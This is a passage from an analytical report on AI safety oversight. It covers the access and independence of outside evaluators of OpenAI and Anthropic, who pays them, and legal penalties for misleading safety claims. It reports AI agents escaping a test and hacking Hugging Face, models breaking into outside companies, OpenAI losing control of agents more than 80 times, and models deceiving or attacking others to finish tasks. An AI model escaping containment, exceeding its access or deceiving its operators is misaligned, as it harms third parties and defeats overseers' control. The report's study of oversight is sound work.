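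| What the monitor may say about redactions | It may publicly dispute them | It may explain how they affect its conclusions | It may say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to the paper's description of AAL-2 than to that of AAL-1, because METR can examine the whole company and does not have to rely on documents the company selected. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1.

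### Staff conversations, attestation and disputes

Apollo can publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be mistaken and an attested statement commits the company in a way that a casual remark does not. But it also gives OpenAI control over the evidence most likely to reveal an overruled warning. Being allowed to report a refusal is of limited help, because OpenAI should also refuse to confirm false statements. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that an employee's account is true. If OpenAI would decline to attest to every false account and half of the true ones, a refusal should reduce the reader's confidence in the account to 54%.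 Apollo can avoid this only by finding other evidence, such as a dated document, which is easier with broad access to the company's records.

Transluce would take a disagreement about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Transluce's terms provide for giving them only to the board committee, which offers little reassurance to a reader who doubts that the committee would act on a bad finding.

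According to Constantin, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is standard practice for security flaws, since publishing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that a developer's argument is weak, and a delay past the model's release would leave the public relying on the developer's account when it mattered most.

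### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two seem to be free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive.

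The choice of interviewees can matter more than their number. Suppose five of 200 employees know about an overruled warning. A monitor who interviews 20 employees at random has a 41% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If the company chooses the 20, it can leave out all five. A search of internal messages might uncover the warning without any interviews. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its list of interviewees to hide something, but an outsider cannot rule it out. Employees are also unlikely to reveal anything awkward if the company will know that they did.

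Mother Jones pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It had also proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under assessment.

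This reply supports the programme as a beginning but does not show that the programme meets Altman's promise. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to understate its access, describes that access as "not comparable" to employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the programme does not fulfil the promise. He hoped that the pilot would lead to something stronger. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

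A narrow scope does little harm if readers draw equally narrow conclusions. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is a sensible place to look for misaligned behaviour, and a thorough study of it could be more useful than a brief review of the whole company. But people may treat a good result as a judgement of OpenAI as a whole. A developer that knows which run an assessor will examine also has less reason to be careful or candid about the others.

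### What a redacted report can still establish

Press reports give different impressions of whether OpenAI can suppress an unfavourable finding. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over publication, and Mother Jones wrote that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. Apollo's published terms address control over what it concludes rather than what it examines. Under those terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

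That wording still leaves some room for abuse. An unfavourable finding may also contain confidential information, so OpenAI could have legitimate grounds to request redactions and be glad that they also remove the unfavourable part. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of any "non-public information", a phrase that could describe most of what an embedded evaluator learns. Anthropic's list of narrow categories is safer for readers because redactions that fall outside it are easier to spot.

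Redactions do much less harm when the monitor controls its own conclusions. Suppose a favourable report should raise an outsider's confidence that a model is safe from 80% to 95%, but the developer has blacked out an important passage. If developers do this in half of the reports on unsafe models and a fifth of those on safe ones, and the monitor cannot comment, the outsider's confidence should fall to 88%. If the monitor has read the passage and states that it does not weaken the conclusion, an outsider who trusts the monitor can return to 95%.

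Redactions keep readers from checking the monitor's reasoning. If a redacted passage describes a capability test, an expert who might have noticed poor elicitation cannot see it. Monitors can limit this problem by marking which conclusions depend on hidden evidence. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) tried to mark where non-public evidence had informed its view. It had seen the unredacted report and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. Readers who do not want to take METR's word can ignore the marked conclusions and see how much of the argument remains.

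A monitor's freedom to complain also makes its silence informative. Transluce may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If its final report contains no such statement, the restrictions probably did not, unless Transluce was worried about losing its access. The same reasoning applies to the list of requests that OpenAI declined, but Transluce can only request records that it knows or suspects exist. Informal conversations with staff are valuable partly because they can reveal what records exist.

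One of Transluce's restrictions cannot be offset in this way. Its agreement prevents it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds that such a model deceives its operators, it can tell OpenAI and the board committee but not the public, and it cannot publish a finding that nothing is wrong either. Its report should therefore hardly change what outsiders believe about these models, which may be OpenAI's most capable.

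## Who chooses and pays the monitor

An evaluator with full access and complete freedom to publish may still soften its findings about a developer it depends on for work. Suppose it makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer and expects the arrangement to last another five years. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing that developer by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the evaluator $2 million on average. Softening the report is also risky, because someone may later discover what it left out. But if the chance of that is only 10%, the damage to the evaluator's reputation would have to exceed $20 million before honesty became more profitable.

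An evaluator can feel pressure to soften its report even if the developer makes no threats, because it knows that a bad report might lose it the client. An evaluator with many similar clients could afford to lose one, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. An evaluator that charges nothing has a similar problem if it needs the developer's permission to study unreleased models, since losing access could end its research.

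A developer can also benefit from choosing the monitor even if every monitor is honest. For example, three evaluators might expose 90%, 60% and 30% of false safety claims and never raise false alarms. If someone picks one of them at random, an outsider who was 80% confident that a model is safe should become 91% confident after a favourable report. If the developer always picks the weakest, the outsider should become only 85% confident.

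### Pollution audits and bond ratings

The best evidence on these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Traditionally, each plant chose its auditor and paid it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

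Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. At least 52 of every 59 plants over the limit must therefore have received a clean report. Someone who knew the true rate would have given any one plant a 41% chance of complying, and a clean report should have raised that to 44% at most.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. If false reports about particulates fell by that much and nothing else changed, a clean report would be right about 80% of the time. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the problem with the old system was its incentives rather than the auditors' characters. The plants assigned to the new system also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard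 deviation.

The trial changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from it how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements are also harder for an AI model than for a chimney, because two evaluators may disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability, while a second engineer can measure the same pollutant in the same unit.

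Bond ratings, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, provide evidence about the effect of who pays the monitor, separate from who chooses it. In 1970, Moody's stopped charging investors for its corporate bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of about 800 bonds issued in the 1970s. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

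S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it expected higher fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. This makes it less likely that S&P had become more optimistic about all bonds. The comparison is good evidence that who pays can affect a judgement, even at an established firm with a reputation to protect. It does not show which agency was more accurate, since the higher rating may be the correct one.

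### Who pays AI evaluators

METR has more financial independence than most evaluators. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million. METR told CNBC that it accepted no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. Because donors fund it, METR can offend a developer without having to lay off staff.

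METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products, but it still depends on developers in other ways. According to NPR, it acknowledged that this free computing and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies." METR deserves some credit for publishing this, but readers still have to guess how much the conflict of interest affected the findings.

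Donors can have their own preferences about what a monitor finds. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. If such ties made an evaluator too quick to raise the alarm, its reassurances would be more credible. For example, if an outsider is 80% confident that a model is safe, and an evaluator flags 90% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones, a favourable report should raise the outsider's confidence to 97%, while an unfavourable one would mean only a 53% chance that the model is unsafe. If the evaluator is instead too friendly to developers, and flags 40% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones, a favourable report should raise that confidence only to 87%, while an unfavourable one would mean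 a 91% chance that the model is unsafe.

Anthropic pays one of its embedded evaluators directly. In September 2026 it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. As NPR pointed out, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. The companies did not address the possible conflict in their press releases. An unfavourable report could therefore put Accenture's other work with Anthropic at risk, as well as the evaluation fee.

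Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. Nothing suggests that Accenture has done anything similar. Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent and there was no settled system for funding evaluators, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. CNBC also reported that Anthropic was discussing trials with METR and other non-profits that planned to use their own funds.

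Evaluators' short deadlines reflect their weak bargaining position. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, said that developers "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. A monitor that refuses a rushed test gives up its chance to influence the release, and the developer can find a less demanding evaluator.

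### When evaluators and developers share staff

Few people have the skills to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had worked at Apollo. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need this expertise and will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

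These moves bring useful knowledge to evaluators, because someone who has run a developer's tests knows where the shortcuts are. But Koivula and Tlaie warn that former employees may own shares in a company they assess, and may not be able to sell them for some time. An evaluator with $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $100,000 by publishing a critical report that reduced their value by 5%. Evaluators may also hope to work for the developer later. This is a weaker reason to expect leniency, because finding a serious problem is a good way to show they are worth hiring.

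Evaluators' social ties to developers are harder to regulate than their shareholdings. METR disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI companies' staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with developers' employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs a person's skills against their potential bias. A strict ban on such ties could leave METR without enough qualified evaluators.

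### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Monitors also rely on a developer's employees, whose careers the developer controls. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information and violating company policies. The violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with the evaluator. On 9 October, it said that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over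 AI risks* (2026) noted that the company did not give more specific details of what they had done.

Tomek Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He replied that "talking to METR was my job" (Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’*, 2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. According to the Associated Press, a letter stated that he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

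The third, Jasmine Wang, disputed a different matter with OpenAI: her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive. The three also said that board members and senior executives had known about their communication with outsiders.

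OpenAI and the researchers agree that contact with an evaluator was part of the dispute, but disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. Whichever side is right, an evaluator's contacts with staff would be less useful if employees cannot tell which conversations are allowed. Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. He is an interested party, and nobody has independently confirmed how widespread the fear is.

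In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence. But he argues that its statement that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations is little evidence that it supports open discussion, because it would claim to do so either way. He suggests judging the company by whether it grants the letter's request for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The lists of pre-approved staff in OpenAI's November agreements make some conversations safer, but they may also discourage everyone else from talking.

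The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. But in November OpenAI signed up METR as one of its four assessors, although for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the dismissals, but it doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them, because a company could want METR's assessment and still want less informal contact between METR and its own staff.

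### Making developers accept a monitor

Some remedies make it more likely that a monitor checks a developer, but don't change who chooses or pays the monitor. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a one-page document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Companies that ignore it risk embarrassment, but a company can hire a lenient auditor and still say that it complied. The accord does not specify how developers should fund monitors or how much access to give them. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, as Mowshowitz noted, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise of employee-like access.

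Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluations of their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code was in effect in December 2026, but signing is optional, and the EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators, according to NPR. The main objection is that the developer still chooses the evaluator and is the first to judge whether an exception applies.

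Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. A mandate would improve an auditor's bargaining position, because the developer could no longer threaten to skip the audit. Kokotajlo wants the law to also specify how extensive outside evaluations must be, and NPR reported around the start of October that no law yet did this. However, audits were already mandatory in Gujarat when almost nine in ten offending plants received clean reports. If developers choose among auditors that compete for their business, a mandate may mainly increase demand for lenient ones.

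A mandate does help with problems that the developer has missed. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point to Anthropic's discovery that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. A compulsory audit of those records might have found the breaches sooner, even if Anthropic had chosen the auditor, because Anthropic didn't know about the breaches and so had no reason to want them hidden.

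### Changing what the monitor stands to lose

Other remedies change the monitor's own incentives. The table compares them with private agreements like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Who chooses the monitor | Who pays | What a lenient monitor could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | The developer | The developer, donors or the monitor itself | Its reputation |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Its reputation and political support |
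| Licensed verification organisation | Usually the developer, from an approved list | Usually the developer | Its licence |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | Future assignments |
| Insurer | The developer chooses the insurer | The developer, through its premium | The money it pays out in claims |

A government institute does not need to win a developer's business, and if it also has a legal right of access, the developer cannot shut it out after an unfavourable report. The UK AI Security Institute has public funding but relies on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, so it has only part of this protection. The main objection to government monitors is that they answer to politicians, who may also want reassuring results. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC described him as unwilling to impede an industry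 that is driving the economy. Europe's 2010 bank stress tests show that public supervisors can also set tests that are too easy.

Under a licensing system, the government approves private verification organisations and can withdraw a licence from one that does poor work. This could change the incentives of the evaluator that stood to lose $2 million by being honest. At a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty for softening its report had to exceed $20 million to deter it. If a regulator repeated enough of the evaluator's checks to raise that chance to 40%, the threat of losing a licence worth just over $5 million would be enough. A regulator that issues licences but never repeats any checks would add much less.

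The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026, and it was still a bill when CNBC covered it in October. Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom helped draft the bill, argues that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep developers' business. He and Hadfield expect it to create a market that attracts engineers and auditors to the field.

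California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills into law in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. Californian laws normally take effect on the 1 January after they are signed. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that creates a pilot scheme with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has asked a commission to study the idea.

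AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the main objection to these schemes: developers would typically still select and pay whoever certifies them. If certification brings legal protection, developers gain more from finding an organisation that grants it easily. Connecticut's certificates would help a company in court without fully shielding it from liability, and AI Frontiers described SB 813 as shielding developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards. (The essay describes SB 813 as having failed, but later reports say it was signed.)

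Pooled funding comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would move on from each developer after a set period. A contribution of 0.05% of a leading company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would come to roughly $10–50 million, similar to what large listed companies pay for financial audits. If assessors could expect their next assignment whatever they reported, they would no longer lose money by being honest.

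The fund would still depend on the developers as a group, and they might cut their contributions if its assessors caused too much trouble. A legal duty to contribute would help, but the fund was still a proposal in December 2026. Random assignment may also be impractical when only one or two organisations can do a particular test. Assessors may still need a developer's cooperation even if they don't need its money, so Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for reporting interference and penalties for companies that retaliate.

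The AI Frontiers essay would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of insured damage. It would expect to pay out an average of $10 million a year, and might charge $12 million. If the true chance is 3%, the average payout is $30 million, and the insurer should expect to lose $18 million a year. It therefore has a good reason to investigate before setting the premium, because it would lose money by undercutting a careful rival that had judged the risk correctly. The proposals for verification organisations that the essay criticises did not include a legal requirement for this insurance, and mandatory cover for AI developers was also still a proposal in December.

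Insurance has encouraged safety inspections before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection system. But an AI catastrophe may do far more damage than a boiler explosion. If an AI system caused $100 billion of harm, an insurer that had covered $1 billion would pay for only 1% of it and would have little reason to prevent the rest. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks may be systemic, in which case many claims could arrive at once and an insurer could not spread its losses.

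Insurers would also need evidence to set premiums. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers have no trusted outside basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification would have to supply one. Insurance could start sooner for smaller, more frequent losses, such as those from agents breaking into other companies' systems, because insurers could check their assessments against each claim.

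## Legal penalties for misleading safety statements

Legal penalties can make a developer lose money when it misdescribes its risk, as an insurer does when it misjudges that risk. If the law penalises only false statements, a developer that calls its model safe will pay more on average when the model is unsafe. This difference in cost makes the statement informative, as it does for education in Spence's model.

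To win a case, a prosecutor needs a claim specific enough to be false and evidence that it was false. Many laws also require evidence that the developer knew the claim was false or had no reasonable basis for believing it. Suppose a misleading assurance lets a developer launch a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million, which it keeps even if it is penalised. If there is a 50% chance that the truth comes out, and then a 50% chance that a prosecutor can prove the developer knew it, the chance of a penalty is 25%. The penalty must then exceed $400 million to deter the developer, compared with $200 million if the prosecutor had to prove only that the claim was false.

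### What each law penalises

| Law | What makes a statement unlawful | Main financial penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | It is materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A large developer makes a false statement about the safety matters the law covers | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
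| EU AI Act | The provider of a general-purpose model intentionally or negligently gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that it requested | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | It is likely to deceive the public | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | It is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Usually no fine for a first offence |
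| US securities law, Rule 10b-5 | It misleads investors about something material, and the company knew or was reckless | Investors' losses, plus any fines |
| US securities law, Section 11 | It is materially false and appears in the document registering a share offering | Investors' losses, up to the offer price |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the law bars these developers from misleading people about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It also bars the largest developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the largest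 developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities is clearly about such a risk, but a false claim that a chatbot gives sound medical advice probably isn't.

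SB 53's good-faith exception covers a statement only if it was both sincere and reasonable, so it does not protect an executive who sincerely believed a claim that no careful person would have made. The law can therefore reach some overconfidence that a law against lying would miss. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception late, when they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. New York's legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, and later amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million.

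The EU's fine increases with the company's size, but this provision covers answers to the Commission's requests, so a misleading system card addressed to the public would not trigger it. The Commission gained the power to impose such fines in August 2026, but it had already punished misleading answers under merger law. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for saying, during its purchase of WhatsApp, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically, when its staff knew that this was possible. Few statements about AI risk would be as easy to disprove, because Facebook's claim was specific and its own staff could show that it was false.

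### Customers and shareholders

General consumer-protection law covers far more statements than SB 53 does, and neither California's Unfair Competition Law nor the federal act requires proof that a company meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal act, can usually impose fines only if a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry was not a lawsuit at that stage, and it is not evidence that any company misled anyone.

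In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue over the safety of chatbots for ordinary users. It alleged that OpenAI suppressed internal warnings and concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). By November, at least eight states had cases against the company. These claims are easier to bring than claims about catastrophic risk because people who used the product say it hurt them.

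Securities law may soon matter more. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion ahead of a planned share offering. A developer that registers shares for sale to the public becomes liable under Section 11 for material falsehoods in the registration document, even if it believed them. If it raised $30 billion and the shares fell by 10% when investors learned that the document misdescribed the company's safeguards, they could claim up to $3 billion, which is 3,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. This risk should make lawyers and underwriters check the document's safety claims closely. A system card is not normally part of that document, so investors who relied on the card would probably have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and show that the developer was at least reckless. Rule 10b-5 also applies to private share sales, so developers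 could face such claims even before a public offering.

Regulators have used securities law against a misleading safety claim. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the company already knew of a safety problem with the aircraft's flight-control software. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The settlement came more than three years after a second crash, so it is limited evidence about deterrence. Securities law also compensates people who paid too much for shares, and an AI model could endanger many people without much affecting the developer's share price.

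### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The state's allegations are untested. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. When Bonta defended the lawsuit in a newsletter the following Sunday, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned no further filing.

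The statements at issue mainly concern OpenAI's precautions rather than its risk ratings. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also describes assurances that OpenAI monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated environments) strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing real damage. Such claims are much easier to prove or disprove in court than "the risk is low", because logs can show who or what was monitoring the models and whether they stayed inside the sandbox.

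The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could deceive or attack others to complete a task, and that it deliberately left out safeguards when it trained and experimented with them. It also alleges that OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate, and broke its internal policies. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

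OpenAI had reason to know that its assurances were wrong if staff ignored the signs, but it may have been sincerely overconfident if staff missed them. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win a deception claim without proving which happened, though a court can consider wilfulness when it sets the penalty.

OpenAI could also dispute what its words meant. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test. If such monitors ran throughout, OpenAI could say that oversight was constant, while the state could reply that the public would have imagined something more effective. The two sides also disagree about whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI described it as "unprecedented", whereas the state calls it "entirely foreseeable" in its complaint,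 arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed.

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute but not SB 53, although SB 53 was in force at the time. The known damage from the Hugging Face attack was far below $1 billion, so to bring a claim under SB 53, the state would have had to argue that the assurances concerned a much larger risk. It would also have faced SB 53's good-faith exception, which the Unfair Competition Law does not have. However, the Unfair Competition Law allows a prosecutor to base a claim on violations of other statutes, so the state could still rely on SB 53 in this case.

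Bonta wants an order stopping the unfair practices, repayment of money people lost through them, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant responsible (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could cost it more than the fines, because it might delay releases.

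OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. If he is right, OpenAI has become more open and careful, but he did not address whether its assurances before July were true. OpenAI may answer that point in court.

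The investigation had already produced some evidence before the state sued. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena at the end of September. OpenAI later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count, and not all of the incidents were necessarily cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI otherwise supplied only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen outside communications. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says it is uncertain how large the problem is because of unanswered questions. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case continues, the state can ask the court to compel OpenAI to produce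 internal records, a power that METR, for example, does not have.

Four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders, since only public prosecutors can win civil penalties under that law. Private claimants must also show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, so the case could fail before a judge considers whether any company misled the public.

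### Fines that are small beside revenue

SB 53's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law classes as large. OpenAI, at $40 billion a year, takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. The fine would not deter the developer in the earlier example, where a misleading assurance brought in $100 million, even if prosecutors won every time. The EU's maximum for a company with $40 billion in revenue would be $1.2 billion, three times the amount needed to deter that developer.

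The penalty that OpenAI could face in California depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million customers to whom OpenAI had made a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A California appeal court accepted a large count in 2022, when it upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 242,000 violations. Johnson & Johnson had distributed marketing material that a court could count, but it is less clear how to count the readers of a system card or a blog post about testing.

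Taking away the developer's profits makes a given fine more effective. If the developer in the example lost its $100 million whenever a prosecutor won, a fine of $300 million on top of that would deter it, rather than $400 million. But it would be difficult to prove how much OpenAI earned from weak oversight of a test, since the test itself earned nothing.

A developer found to have lied also risks its reputation, but readers of a safety claim covered only by SB 53 should not assume that the fine keeps the developer honest.

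### Hedging, silence and avoiding tests

Developers can reduce their liability by making claims that are hard to disprove. If a developer calls a risk "low" and a catastrophe follows, the rating may still have been right, because unlikely events sometimes happen. A stated probability of 1% would be somewhat easier to challenge, particularly if staff had privately estimated 10%. Liability therefore gives developers a reason to avoid the numerical forecasts that would let outsiders check their calibration.

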